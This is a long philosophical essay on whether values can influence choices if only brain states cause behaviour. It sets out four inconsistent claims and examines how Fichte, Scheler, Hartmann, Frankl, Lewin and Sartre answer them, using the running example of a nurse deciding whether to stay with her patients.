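# Can values steer choices if only brain states cause behaviour?

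## The question and the distinctions it needs

One problem in the philosophy of action, which studies what people do on purpose and how to explain it, is whether values can affect choices if only brain states cause behaviour. People often explain a choice by something they hold to be good. For example, a nurse turns down a better-paid post because she values looking after the patients she has. But her refusal is also a physical event. When she says no into a telephone, her lips and tongue move because nerves fire, and the nerves fire because of what happened in her brain a moment earlier. If that chain of causes has no gaps, it is hard to see how the value could also affect what she does. And if it had no effect, then "because she values looking after her patients" looks like a false explanation, or at best a loose way of talking.

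Descartes faced a similar worry about minds. He held that mind and body are radically different kinds of thing, and Princess Elizabeth of Bohemia objected that she could not understand how a mind with no place in space could move a body. According to Kroedel (2013), in *Mental Causation*, Descartes never resolved the dispute with her. Values seem to pose a harder problem than Cartesian minds, because a mind at least has episodes that begin and end. A pain starts and then a person winces, whereas the worth of looking after a patient does not start at a particular time. So a philosopher could fully explain how minds move bodies and still need to explain how values do.

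### What "her value" may mean

"Her value" may mean the good itself, which here is looking after these patients, as distinct from anyone's attitude to it. The patients would still need care if every nurse on the ward had stopped caring. Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing such a good is, and some doubt that any good is independent of people's attitudes. The German philosopher Nicolai Hartmann thought that values are independent. According to the essay *Nicolai Hartmann* (2002), he took them to be ideal entities that entail laws about what ought to be and what people ought to do. Such a value is like a number and unlike a nerve impulse, in that it has no location from which to push anything. In Leszek Kopciuch's summary, Hartmann thought human beings bring values into the world, as intermediaries between ideal values and the real world.

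The same phrase may mean her valuing of that good. Valuing is an attitude. The nurse holds looking after these patients to be good, and she is disposed to act for it. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gave a fuller analysis, which Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, sets out in order to dispute part of it. On Scheffler's account she values the work for its own sake only if four things are true of her:

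- She believes that the work is good.
- She is prone to certain emotions about it, such as relief when a patient goes home.
- She experiences those emotions as fitting, and not as something to be embarrassed about.
- When she deliberates, she treats facts about the patients as reasons.

Kubala grants that people can believe a thing valuable without valuing it. Someone may judge the Icelandic sagas to be great literature and feel nothing for them. He argues that people can also value a thing without believing it valuable. His example is Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of time but takes to football while living in Munich during the 2008 European championship. Rafael learns about the German players, watches the matches in pubs, feels disappointed when Germany loses the final and finds his disappointment appropriate. When asked whether following football is a worthy pursuit,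 he still says no. Kubala rejects the objection that Rafael must believe deep down that football is valuable. He replies that the only grounds for crediting Rafael with this belief would be his emotions and habits, so the belief would explain nothing that they do not already explain.

Not everyone will accept that Rafael values football in the full sense. In ordinary cases, including the nurse's, belief and disposition go together. But whichever way that dispute goes, a thing's worth can exist without anyone valuing it, and the 
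valuing can exist without the worth, so explaining a choice by one is different from explaining it by the other. If following football has no worth, Rafael cannot have gone to the pub because of its worth.

Finally, "her value" may mean the brain state that realises her valuing, that is, the physical state in virtue of which she has the attitude. This state may be the same thing as the valuing, but that needs an argument. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (1998) gives the example of two people thinking about Vienna, whose thoughts may depend on different types of physical state. Likewise, a colleague who values the same patients just as much may have a different type of brain state. If so, valuing as a kind of attitude is not identical with any one kind of brain state. But this nurse's valuing on this particular afternoon could still be identical with a particular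 state of her brain. Philosophers call that claim token identity, and the stronger claim that the kinds are identical type identity.

Kroedel notes that, on a widely held view, what a belief is about depends partly on the believer's surroundings. A man believes that he is holding a glass of *water* partly because water is what he has encountered in the past. The same applies to valuing. The nurse values looking after these patients and not their exact doubles in some other hospital, and perhaps nothing inside her skull corresponds to that difference. Yet all the causes of her lips moving seem to be inside her skull.

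### Reasons, and acting on a value

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. The nurse has a reason to stay, because these patients do better with a nurse who knows them. She also has a reason to go, because the other post pays more. The higher pay is still a reason to go after she has decided to stay, since a reason can be outweighed and remain a reason. A motivating reason is the consideration for which an agent actually acted.

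The same consideration can be both a normative reason and a motivating reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, and it may also be her motivating reason. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That benefit motivates her, but it does not count in favour of her introducing the tax as Chancellor.

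People also act on considerations that are false. Othello kills Desdemona for an infidelity that never took place. Suppose that, unknown to the nurse, the hospital is about to transfer all her patients elsewhere. Then the consideration that moved her, that they would go on needing her, is false. A friend can still explain her refusal by citing a fact about her mind, that she *believed* they would go on needing her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as an explanatory reason, distinct from the motivating one. The distinction matters because the nurse was thinking about her patients rather than her own beliefs when she decided, yet her beliefs look much more like something that could be among the causes of her refusal.

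Someone acts on a value when they do something because they hold that value. Acting in line with a value only requires doing what it favours, for whatever reason. Suppose the nurse values her patients but also dreads the commute to the new post, and she refuses it. If the dread alone moved her, she acted in line with her value but not on it, and nobody listening to the telephone call could tell the difference. The American philosopher Donald Davidson used cases like this, in which an agent has two reasons and acts on one, to argue that the reason for which someone acts is a cause of the action.

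Acting "because" of a good reason requires more than it may seem. The encyclopedia borrows an example from the philosopher Julia Markovits, in which someone runs into a burning house to help a trapped child escape, but only in the hope of praise and reward. The child's danger is a good reason to run in, and in a sense it is the rescuer's reason. But he does not respond to it as the reason it is, because he does not care about the child. The same is true of a nurse who stays because her patients need her, but who cares about their need only because the hospital gives a prize for devotion. Some philosophers say such people lack the right desire, while others say they lack the right kind of knowledge about their reasons.

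However, acting on a value does not seem to require having it in mind. Captain Sullenberger, who landed an airliner without any deaths after its engines lost thrust, said that he had not been thinking about the lives at stake and suggested that doing so would have distracted him. It would be odd to conclude that he was not acting on how much he valued those lives.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

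The problem about the nurse comes from four claims, each of which has something going for it:

1. Values steer choices.
2. Only what causes behaviour steers it.
3. Only earlier physical states cause behaviour.
4. A value is not an earlier physical state.

People assume the first whenever they explain a choice by a value. To say that the nurse's value steered her means that it helped determine what she chose, and was not just a flattering description of a choice that something else determined.

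The second claim can seem obviously true, because it is hard to see how a value steered her if it neither caused nor changed any of her movements. But "steer" is a metaphor taken from helmsmen, who steer by causing movement. The rules of chess settle which moves a player will consider without pushing anyone's hand. A defender of the second claim will answer that the rules have this influence only through a player who has learned them, and that learning is a causal process. Much of the dispute about values depends on whether that answer is good enough.

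The third claim is stronger than causal closure, the principle that usually supports it. Causal closure is the claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. (Kroedel calls it completeness, and his wording leaves out "sufficient".) It implies that something physical was enough to produce the movements of the nurse's lips, but not that nothing else produced them as well. When two members of a firing squad hit the prisoner, for example, each shot is sufficient for the death and both are causes. Getting from closure to the third claim requires a further premise, which Kroedel calls non-redundancy: if an event has a physical cause, it has no nonphysical causes. The nurse's refusal is a physical event with a cause, so by closure it has a sufficient physical cause, and by non-redundancy it has no cause of any other kind. Since causes come before their effects,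 only earlier physical states caused it. Closure is well regarded among philosophers, but non-redundancy has had more critics.

The fourth claim is close to obvious for the good itself. The fact that these patients are worth looking after is not a physical state that anything was in at ten past four.

Now suppose that all four are true.

- By claim 1, some value steered the nurse's refusal.
- Whatever steers behaviour causes it (claim 2), so this value caused her refusal.
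- Whatever causes behaviour is an earlier physical state (claim 3), so this value was an earlier physical state.
- But no value is an earlier physical state (claim 4).

That is a contradiction, so at least one of the four claims is false, but the argument does not show which. Any three are consistent and together entail that the fourth is false, so each side can present its view as the conclusion of a valid argument.

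The derivation works only if "value" means the same thing in the first claim and in the last. If it means the good itself, claim 4 is secure but claim 1 is doubtful. If it means the nurse's valuing, claim 1 is hard to deny but claim 4 is open to question. If it means a brain state, claim 4 is false and the puzzle disappears, but "value" no longer refers to what she cares about, since she is not staying for the sake of her brain. One serious answer is that the whole problem rests on this ambiguity, and that there is no conflict because her valuing steers her choice and the good itself does not. On this answer, the fact that the patients are worth looking after helps explain why she stayed only by way of her believing it, and she would have stayed even if she had been wrong. Some philosophers find that plainly correct, while others think it leaves out what the explanation was about.

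Philosophers of mind set out a neighbouring problem in the same manner. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, lists four jointly inconsistent claims about mental and physical properties, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* sorts the contending views by the principle that each gives up. The positions on values sort in the same way:

- Defenders of the summons view hold that a value causes nothing and steers by calling on an agent to bring something about. They reject claim 2. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, in *Man's Search for Meaning*, wrote of a person's values that "they do not push him, but rather pull him". Some reject claim 3 as well, because they think that a person who answers the call starts something that earlier physical states had not settled.
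- Causal theorists of action, with Davidson at their head, hold that an action is behaviour that the agent's mental states cause in the right way. They reject claim 4 for valuing, which they count among the agent's physical states.
- Defenders of non-causal accounts of reasons reject claim 2 without any talk of a call. In their view a reason explains the nurse's refusal by showing what she was aiming at, and it need not be a cause to do that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes such theories as widely rejected.
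- Believers in higher-level causes reject claim 3. They say that her valuing caused the refusal and that the brain state realising it did so too, and they deny that the two compete. Weslake calls the corresponding view about mental properties compatibilism.
- Sceptics reject claim 1 and conclude that her value made no difference to what she did. The most sweeping version is epiphenomenalism, on which no mental event has any physical effect. Kroedel draws out how much that would cost: if an intentional action requires that intentions and desires cause bodily movements, then nobody has ever performed one.

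## The view that a value calls on an agent and causes nothing

Defenders of the summons view can grant that no value has ever caused a bodily movement. They think a value steers a choice somewhat as a request does. A person who grasps the value finds that there is something for her to do, and she does it or declines. The idea of a summons that leaves its hearer free comes from the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who was writing about people calling on one another. Later writers, above all Hartmann, kept the idea that the hearer is free but dropped the requirement that someone issue the summons.

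### Fichte's summons and Scheler's powerless spirit

In *Foundations of Natural Right* (1796), Fichte tried to explain how anyone first becomes aware of herself as a free agent. The explanation seemed circular, because a person cannot think of herself as acting unless she is aware of some object to act on, but Fichte also held that she cannot be aware of an object without thinking of herself as acting. To escape the circle, he looked for an object that shows a person her own freedom, and he thought that only another rational being could provide one, by summoning her to act. For example, a father who always dresses his small daughter might hold out a shoe one morning and wait. If she understands him, she understands that it is up to her what to do next.

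A summons cannot cause its answer the way a shove causes a stumble. When a father asks his daughter to put on her shoe, she may put it on or throw it across the room. Fichte thought that she uses her freedom in either case, because someone who understands a summons and declines it has also made a choice. If the father pushes her foot into the shoe, he is no longer summoning her to do anything. Fichte also held that bringing up a child consists of such summonses, and that a human being becomes human only among other human beings.

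Fichte accepted that a summons works through the senses. The girl sees the shoe because light reaches her eyes, and to that extent her father does affect her. But Fichte denied that this effect settles what she does next. The worth of looking after the sick differs from this summons because nobody means anything by it, as the father does by holding out the shoe. "Calls" is therefore a metaphor when applied to a value, and anyone who uses it must explain what takes the place of the speaker. Hausen (2019) doubts that worth alone can amount to a demand in the full sense. He traces obligation to the goods that people receive from birth onwards, for which they owe the givers a worthy response. He concludes that an ethics of values supports only a weaker ought, on which what is good should come about if it can and if certain conditions hold. So the worth of good nursing may leave open whether this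 particular nurse has to provide it.

Max Scheler, whose ethics of values influenced Hartmann's, argued in *The Human Place in the Cosmos* (1928) that all the energy for a valuable action comes from the drives, such as hunger and sexual desire. Spirit, his term for the capacity to grasp what things are and what they are worth apart from one's own needs, has no power of its own. It guides a person by presenting ideas and values to some drives and withholding them from others. Scheler credited Hartmann with the underlying principle that the higher kinds of being and value are by nature weaker.

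On Scheler's account, spirit affects which drive wins by presenting or withholding values, though the values themselves are not a second force alongside the muscles. It is unclear how spirit could do this with no power, and any power would make it a cause. Scheler replaced the question of how a value moves a body with the question of how spirit presents a value to a drive, which seems no easier to answer.

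### Hartmann's account of purposive action

Hartmann worked out the view in most detail. His *Ethics* (1926) contains over two hundred pages on freedom, and Kopciuch (2025), in *Nicolai Hartmann’s Conception of Free Will in the Context of the Debate*, notes that Scheler found this interest in free will "exaggerated". For Hartmann, each real thing exists in time and exists only once, whereas values are general and timeless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicolai Hartmann*, he compared people's awareness of values to a spotlight that wanders over an unchanging landscape, so different cultures see different parts of it.

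In the third volume Hartmann wrote that "of themselves values have no power to move what actually exists". The Gifford Lectures' *The Plus of Determination*, which defends much of his account, quotes this remark and his explanation that such power can come only from an actual person who commits herself to the values. But as Kopciuch explains, Hartmann also held that people without any grasp of values would be blind, because they could not tell from biological inclinations alone what was worth doing.

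This weakness matters to Hartmann's ethics. A person who had to do whatever she saw to be good would bring good things about, but Hartmann thought she would show no moral goodness, because she would only be passing the values on. Real people do not always act on the values they see. Hartmann wrote that even somebody with complete insight into values and unlimited power would not make the world perfect. He credited Fichte with seeing how this gap between what a person ought to do and what she wills bears on freedom.

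Hartmann analysed purposive action into three steps. Suppose the nurse decides on Tuesday to get a patient with a mended hip home by Friday.

1. She sets the end in advance. His being at home on Friday is not yet real, and on Tuesday it exists only in her thought. Setting it as an end also requires her to see something good in it.
2. She chooses the means backward from the end. To go home he must be able to climb his stairs, so he has to practise on Thursday, so she needs to book the physiotherapist, so she has to make a telephone call now.
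3. She makes the call, and ordinary causes produce the end forward through the same series. The call leads to the booking, the booking to the practice, and the practice to his going home.

Scanziani (2019), in *Das teleologische Denken bei Nicolai Hartmann*, stresses that the steps relate to time differently. The first two take place in the nurse's consciousness. She can jump ahead to Friday in thought and work back to Tuesday, even though her thinking happens on Tuesday and takes time. The third step happens outside her consciousness and runs only forward in time. Hartmann added that nobody can tell just by looking at such a series of causes whether somebody selected it for an end or it came together by chance.

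The nurse's future end, on Friday, has no effects; all the effects come from what she does on Tuesday. Scanziani reports that Hartmann thought it a mistake to say the end causes her actions, because this treats purpose as ordinary causation running backward from something that does not yet exist. She can choose a telephone call as her means only because telephone calls have regular effects. If causes had less regular effects, her purposes would be harder to achieve.

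Hartmann was equally firm that nature has no purposes. In *New Ways of Ontology* (1953), he traced the belief that it does to an old habit of interpreting all events by analogy with human action. He also thought that a world with an overall purpose would leave people no room for their own. Kopciuch explains that, for Hartmann, an order of causes is open to further factors, while a plan is closed because adding a further goal turns the old one into a means. If the whole universe aimed at some final good, the nurse's aim for Friday would be one more step towards it.

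Hartmann thought that purposes could join the order of causes without suspending any of them, because that order is open. He called what purposes contribute a "plus" of determination. Every cause already at work keeps its full effect, but the result differs from what it would have been without the new factor. The Gifford Lectures compare this to push-ball, a game in which a crowd pushes a huge ball. A newcomer can affect where the ball goes without removing any other player, but he cannot fully control it. On this account, freedom requires no gap in the causes. Vaccaro (2024), in *Determinazione e libertà in Nicolai Hartmann*, explains how well this fits with Hartmann's belief that nothing real could have happened otherwise than it did. An event becomes possible only when all its conditions are present, and then it is also necessary. But the conditions for a human action are incomplete until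 the person's decision completes them.

### Frankl on drives and values

Frankl brought the same contrast into psychiatry. Logotherapy, the therapy he founded, treats the search for meaning as the main human motive, whereas Freud stressed pleasure and Alfred Adler stressed power. Frankl insisted that this search is not a drive, and Bulka (1969), in *An Analysis of the Viability of Frankl's Logotherapeutic System*, reconstructs his reason. A drive such as hunger pushes a person to act by creating tension, and the pushing stops once the drive is satisfied. If people sought meaning in that way, they would take up worthwhile tasks to relieve their own tension, and the nurse would be looking after her patients to stop feeling restless. Frankl thought that this gets her aim wrong, because what draws her is outside her.

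He also thought that people can refuse both their drives and their values. In his view, people have instincts but are not controlled by them, and anyone who follows an instinct must have been able to reject it. One of his examples was a pair of identical twins, one of whom became a cunning criminal and the other an equally cunning criminologist, so their inherited cunning did not determine how they used it. His other evidence came from the concentration camps, where he had been a prisoner. Freud had predicted that hunger would erase the differences between people, but Frankl saw some prisoners behave like beasts and others like saints.

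Neither example shows that anybody was free in the sense he needed. The twins had the same genes, but no two people have the same history, and thousands of unnoticed differences might explain their different careers. Bulka similarly asks why anyone should generalise from the few saints in the camps, who may have had saintly instincts, and ignore the many prisoners whom conditions did shape. The answer he finds in Frankl is that freedom is a capacity people seldom use. But if people can have this capacity without ever using it, the prisoners could have had it whatever they did, so the camps cannot have been evidence for it.

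Frankl's belief that values are independent of people also has less support than the rest of his view requires. Bulka says that Frankl offers no proof of it. Frankl argues that a healthy person reaches for something beyond herself, which she could not do if values were only her own ideas, so they must be more than that. At most this shows that people do better when they believe that something outside them is worth their effort. That belief could help them even if it were false, as a belief about a placebo can.

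### The argument and its premises

Fichte, Scheler, Hartmann and Frankl disagree about a good deal, but the last two clearly share an argument, which goes like this:

1. A value is not an event.
2. A value often concerns something that does not yet exist.
3. A person who grasps a value can refuse it.
4. Causes are events, they exist before their effects, and nobody can refuse them.
5. So a value is not a cause of what people do.
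6. But values do steer what people do.
7. So values steer without causing, by calling on people who are free to answer.

The first premise is hard to deny about the good itself. Whether it rules out causation is less clear, because people often cite causes that are not events. For example, a bridge may fall because its steel was brittle, and brittleness is a standing condition. Perhaps the worth of looking after the sick is a standing condition too. But the steel became brittle at some date, and engineers can compare the bridge with others whose steel is sound. Hartmann's values never vary, so nobody can compare how nurses act when looking after the sick has worth with how they act when it has none. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that these values cause nothing.

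But the same fact makes it harder to claim that values steer choices. If the value is the same every day, it cannot explain why the nurse stayed late on Tuesday and went home on time on Wednesday. A good reply is that the value stayed the same but the situation changed, because a patient was frightened on Tuesday and not on Wednesday. The 2002 essay *Nicolai Hartmann* makes a similar point, that people are more likely to feel what ought to be when real things fall short of it or are under threat. But a patient's fear is a real state at a particular time, and it can be a cause.

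As for the second premise, hardly anybody thinks that a future event causes a present one, and some ends never come about. If the patient falls on Thursday and stays in hospital, the nurse still booked the physiotherapist so that he could go home on Friday, but his going home can't have caused the booking, because it never happened. The premise is limited to "often", though, so it doesn't cover every case. A woman who keeps up her grandfather's orchard, for example, values something that already exists. And even when the end lies in the future, Hartmann's own first step includes something present, the nurse's thought of the patient at home. Causal theorists will say that this thought caused the booking.

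Refusal is the most interesting of the three. Most people know what it is like to see that they ought to telephone an old friend and then not do it. This does seem unlike being pushed downstairs. But causes often fail to have their usual effects because something else gets in the way, as when an aspirin doesn't cure a headache. Perhaps the man who doesn't telephone felt some urge to do so, but laziness or embarrassment was stronger. To rule this out, a defender of the summons view has to say that the man could have either telephoned or not with all his feelings, habits and thoughts exactly as they were.

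Hartmann cannot easily say that, because he believed that real events could not have happened otherwise. He tried to avoid the difficulty by distinguishing the will's relation to real conditions, such as instinct and social pressure, from its relation to values, which are not real. The will is free towards real conditions only in the positive sense that it adds something of its own. It is also free towards values in the negative sense that it can say yes or no to them. On this account, nothing real is left unsettled. Kopciuch objects that the person who says yes or no is real, and that her decision is a real event even if what she decides about is ideal. If neither nature nor the values settle her decision, then something in the real world is unsettled, and Hartmann has to accept the indeterminism that he denied. Hartmann would presumably answer that she settles it herself. But if what she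 is already like determines how she settles it, she could not have decided otherwise. If it does not, something real is still unsettled, as Kopciuch argues.

The Gifford Lectures recommend that Hartmann accept the second option. They argue that he feared indeterminism because he equated an undetermined will with blind chance, and that deliberately choosing between what attracts us and what we take to be our duty is quite unlike a random jump. Such a choice does not feel random, but if everything about the nurse, including how clearly she sees the value, is compatible with both her staying and her leaving, then her seeing the value does not explain why she stayed rather than left, and the value steers her less the freer she is to refuse it.

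So the premises give good support to the negative conclusion that the good itself, at least as Hartmann conceives it, is not a cause. They give much less support to the positive conclusion, which depends on the claim that values steer what people do. A critic can reply that people's valuing steers them, rather than the values themselves.

### A call must be registered

A value's call can steer an agent only if the agent registers it. If the nurse never notices that the man in the corner bed is lonely, the worth of keeping him company does not affect what she does that evening. When she does notice, that is an event at a particular time. There is every reason to think that it involves an event in her brain, since a drug that prevented the relevant change in her brain would also keep her from walking over to his bed.

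Either this brain event is enough to make her stand up and walk across the ward, and the value does nothing further, or something non-physical must also contribute. In the second case, her legs move partly because of something that physics leaves out, and the defender of the summons view must explain, as Descartes had to, how something non-physical can move a body.

The first possibility is more attractive because the nurse can be mistaken. If she thinks the man is lonely, but he isn't and would like to be left to read, she feels called just as strongly and still walks over, though her visit has no value that could have called her. This suggests that the feeling is enough to make her walk over, whether or not he is lonely.

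It is also hard to explain how a person registers a timeless value. The nurse sees the man because light from him reaches her eyes, but values reflect no light. Hartmann held that she feels values, and that this feeling is passive because a person cannot decide what to feel to be good. He described the feeling as the way the value "modifies consciousness", which sounds like causing something. He would deny that it is, because he distinguished the relation between one event and the next from the relation between a principle and the cases that fall under it. Relations of the second kind do exist. For example, a ward sister cannot divide thirteen patients equally among four nurses because thirteen is a prime number, but the number does not physically act on the patients.

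However, the comparison with numbers works against Hartmann. Thirteen patients cannot be split into equal groups of two or more on any ward, whether or not anyone has noticed. Value-feeling differs from one person to the next, as it must if cultures and individuals perceive different values. When one nurse feels that a patient deserves company and her colleague feels nothing, the value is the same for both of them, so it cannot explain the difference, but their upbringing, tiredness and brains can. Hartmann allowed that people can train their sensitivity to values, but training has ordinary causes. Kopciuch mentions that the critic Hans Michael Baumgartner found Hartmann's account of this feeling contradictory, because it seems to make the feeling both receptive and not receptive.

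In reply to the objection as a whole, Hartmann would accept that the nurse registers the value but deny that registering it settles what she does. He distinguished value cognition from the decision to realise the value and from its realisation. The nurse can feel vividly that the man needs company and still go home. Before she acts on the value, she commits herself to it, and so makes it one of the things that determine what she does. The brain event is therefore one of the conditions of her action, but it is not sufficient for it.

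This amounts to choosing the second possibility and denying that it has serious drawbacks. Hartmann defended that denial by arguing that the law of cause and effect means only that nothing can cancel a cause's contribution once the cause is at work. The law doesn't require the list of causes to be complete, so a purpose can be added without breaking it. He also thought such additions are normal. In his picture of the world, living things have forms of organisation that matter lacks, minds have forms that mere living things lack, and the human will would be the latest addition.

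Hartmann is right that adding a cause does not violate the law he states. But under causal closure, the physical causes are always sufficient to produce the effect. The newcomer at push-ball is a body and pushes with his arms, so his push is consistent with closure. If the nurse's commitment is also physical, then her action has sufficient physical causes and Hartmann's "plus" adds nothing to them. If it is not physical, and her legs would have stayed still without it, then the physical causes were not sufficient and closure is false. Hartmann's reply therefore works only for someone prepared to give up closure, and his analysis of purpose does not provide the evidence about brains and bodies needed to decide whether to do so.

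The series of novelties helps him only to a limited extent. The Gifford Lectures examine the claim that living things already show something beyond chemistry, and find no persuasive case below the level of sensation. Their best example is a dog that runs to the far corner of the garden because it sees where the ball has gone. Seeing the ball obviously makes a difference, but a causal theorist has no reason to deny this and will add that the seeing happens in the dog's brain.

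A more modest version of the summons view would choose the first possibility. Its defenders would say that the brain event moves the nurse's legs and the value determines whether she is right to go. She responds to something real if the man is lonely, and makes a mistake if he wants to read. This position is coherent and preserves the thought that she answers to something outside herself. But it makes the value a standard for judging her choice, which is less than Hartmann and Frankl claimed when they said that values need her or pull her.

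### Lewin on inviting objects

The German psychologist Kurt Lewin took the experience of being called as seriously as these philosophers did. In a 1926 essay on intention, will and need, he described how things invite people to act. A step invites a two-year-old to climb up and jump down, a dog invites stroking, and a piece of cake invites eating. He called this *Aufforderungscharakter*, which contains *Aufforderung*, Fichte's word for a summons. English translators settled on "valence".

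Lewin noticed that the invitations depend on the person's state. Someone who intends to post a letter is drawn to the first postbox on his way and posts the letter there. The next postbox doesn't attract him. If he had merely formed a habit of reacting to postboxes, posting the letter should have strengthened the habit and made the second box more attractive. Lewin concluded that forming the intention had created a tension in him, much as hunger does, and that posting the letter released it. Frankl would not have liked this explanation, because he wanted to distinguish the search for meaning from this kind of tension.

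Yet in a 1943 paper on the "field at a given time", Lewin held that behaviour depends only on the field at that time. By "field" he meant a person together with her surroundings as they exist for her. Past and future events have no direct effect on behaviour. A person's hopes and plans do affect it, because they belong to her present field even though what she hopes for does not. So Lewin could comfortably say both that the cake invites the child and that only present facts move the child.

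This limits what the experience of being called can prove. The experience is good evidence of how valuing seems to the person doing it. The nurse's attention is on the man in the corner bed, and a theory that described her as noticing an itch and scratching it would get her experience wrong. But she would have the same experience if Lewin were right about its causes. She does not feel her neurons firing when she winces at a burn either, and nobody infers that the wince had no physical cause. Hartmann claimed only that people's awareness of determining themselves, together with their sense of responsibility and guilt, makes free will highly probable. Even that requires these experiences to be less likely if present causes settled everything, and he needed a reason to think they would be.

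The postbox does not prove that values are projections, either. A glass of water looks inviting mainly to thirsty people, and it is also good for them. Their thirst explains why they notice the water, but it doesn't settle whether the good they see in it was there before they looked.

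## Sartre's view that a project gives motives their force

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), the French existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre argued that things matter to a person only in light of something she is trying to do, which he called her project. A project can be an errand or a career, though long undertakings that shape a whole life are the most important in his theory. Hartmann and Frankl thought that people discover values, whereas Sartre thought that values arise together with projects. He agreed with them that nothing pushes a person into acting on a value, but he argued for this differently.

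### The worker of 1830

Sartre thought that hardship moves workers to revolt only once they can picture a better life. He imagined a French worker in 1830 who has always been poor. If his employer cuts his wages, the worker may revolt, because he can easily picture a life that is wretched but less wretched than the one he now faces. But he does not find his ordinary hardship intolerable. He lacks the education to picture a society without it, so it seems to him just how things are. Once he can picture such a society, he decides that he cannot bear his old life, and his hardship moves him to revolt although it is no worse than before.

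Cardin's *Liberté individuelle et action historique dans L'Etre et le néant de Sartre* gives more detail on another of Sartre's examples, the silk weavers of Lyon. In 1831 they revolted because their wages had fallen, and they took the city, but they gave up the struggle because they did not know what to do with their victory. According to Sartre, they could imagine their old wages but not a different kind of society.

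Sartre divided the worker's change of mind into two steps. The worker thinks of a happiness that his class could have and does not have. Then he compares his present life with it and concludes, "I am not happy." Sartre drew a general argument from this:

1. To act is to try to bring about an end, and an end is something that is not yet the case.
2. An existing state, such as an economic system or a mood, is only what it is. It contains no reference to what is not the case.
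3. So no existing state can by itself supply an end.
4. So no existing state can by itself produce an act.

Sartre concluded that only a free being can act, because setting a goal requires stepping back from every existing state, including one's own past.

The first premise holds despite some apparent counterexamples. Morriston (1977), in *Freedom, Determinism, and Chance in the Early Philosophy of Sartre*, mentions a careless smoker who blows up a powder magazine. The smoker was aiming to get rid of his cigarette, not to cause an explosion. Soldiers who defend ground they have already won also have an end that is not yet the case, since they want to hold it tomorrow.

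The second premise is less secure, as Sartre's own example shows. The worker can easily picture a better wage because he was earning one last week, so an existing state, his memory of that wage, seems to have supplied him with an end. Sartre would answer that the memory is only a fact about him, and that he could remember the old wage and still accept the cut. That is true, but it shows only that the memory is not enough by itself, just as a spark cannot start a fire without fuel and oxygen. The memory might be enough together with his hunger, his temper and the sight of his neighbours building a barricade.

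Simone de Beauvoir, Sartre's lifelong companion, denied that even all these conditions together would be enough. In *The Ethics of Ambiguity* (1947), she was replying to Marxists, who held that workers' hopes and revolts reflect their economic conditions. She pointed out that workers can understand their situation in more than one way. The German working class had let itself be lured away from revolution, she wrote, while the American one slept in the comfort that capitalism allowed it. But German and American workers differed in wages, history and much else, so the comparison has the same weakness as Frankl's story of the twins.

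### Motif and mobile

Sartre thought that every act has a motive. He criticised defenders of free will for looking for choices that nothing motivates, because an act with no motive would be absurd. He agreed with determinists that even raising one's right hand rather than one's left has a motive, but he objected that they never asked what makes something a motive.

Sartre used two French words for what moves a person. The *motif* is a fact about the situation that the agent takes as a reason. The *mobile* is something about the agent, such as a desire or fear. Hazel Barnes's English translation of the book renders *motif* as "cause", which is confusing because Sartre denied that a *motif* makes anyone do anything. Morriston prefers "reason". When the nurse crosses the ward to sit with the man in the corner bed, his loneliness is the *motif* and her concern for him is the *mobile*. A fire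 inspector might walk past the same man and notice only that his bed blocks an exit. In Sartre's view, the man's loneliness is a reason for the nurse because she has taken on the care of patients, and the blocked exit is a reason for the inspector because he has taken on something else.

The *mobile* depends on an end just as much. In a passage reprinted in the anthology *Jean-Paul Sartre* (2001), a man accepts a miserable salary out of fear. He fears starving, and Sartre argued that this fear makes sense only because the man aims to stay alive and values his life. He concluded that "the motive is an integral part of the act", as is the end, and does not come first and produce it. *Handout 8*, Lotz's lecture notes on the chapter, applies the same reasoning to someone who runs away for fear of dying. Sartre therefore counted running away in terror as no less free than a calm decision.

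This makes deliberation less important than it seems. When the nurse weighs her patients against the higher salary, each consideration already has the weight that her project gives it. Sartre thought that by the time she exercises her will, she has already decided and is only announcing the result. She need not have been thinking about her project. Morriston explains that Sartre's agents always have an implicit sense of what they are doing, even when they are not thinking about it. For example, someone helping his friend Peter thinks about Peter, and will probably help less well if he starts thinking about his own efforts instead.

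Sartre rejects claim 2 of the problem about values because he thinks an end steers an act without causing it. He also rejects claim 3, at least for acts, because he thinks no earlier state produces them.

### Value as what a person lacks

In Part Two of the book, Sartre had already described value as something a person lacks. He illustrated lack with a crescent moon, which is missing nothing in itself but looks incomplete to someone who has the full moon in mind. In the same way, the worker's life becomes a life without justice or leisure when he compares it with one that has them.

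Sartre also thought that people are incomplete in a way that no reform could fix. A conscious person can always ask what to do next, so someone who works as a nurse is never a nurse in the settled way that a stone is a stone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Paul Sartre* describes the unity of her self as a task and not a given. According to Sartre, she wants to be as complete as a stone while remaining conscious and free. Nobody can be both, but he thought that everyone tries, and that this missing completeness underlies all the particular things people value.

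De Beauvoir applied this view to ethics, writing that it is "desire which creates the desirable". She refused to believe in unconditioned values that would stand like things in the way of a person's freedom. Hartmann would say that a nurse who feels nothing for the lonely man has failed to perceive a value. De Beauvoir and Sartre cannot say that, because they held that there is no value to perceive until somebody cares about something. They can agree with Frankl that a healthy person reaches for something beyond herself, but they would add that it is worth reaching for because she has made it her goal.

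Sartre's account fits some kinds of valuing better than others. A worker who wants justice certainly lacks it. But a woman may admire the courage of somebody who died centuries ago, and not be trying to bring anything about. Sartre could suggest that she wishes she were braver, and perhaps some admirers do, but others seem only to think well of the person they admire.

### The original project

We understand an act by its end, and we usually understand that end by a larger one. The nurse telephones the physiotherapist to get a patient home, and she wants him home because she has made it her work to look after people. Sartre thought that if we keep asking why, we eventually reach an original project, which is a person's choice of a whole way of being in the world. Morriston's examples are a person who resolves to become the thief that others say he is, another who resolves to be the one who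 saves the world, and a third who resolves to be the rejected son. People may find it very hard to say what their original project is, and Sartre proposed a kind of psychoanalysis to uncover it.

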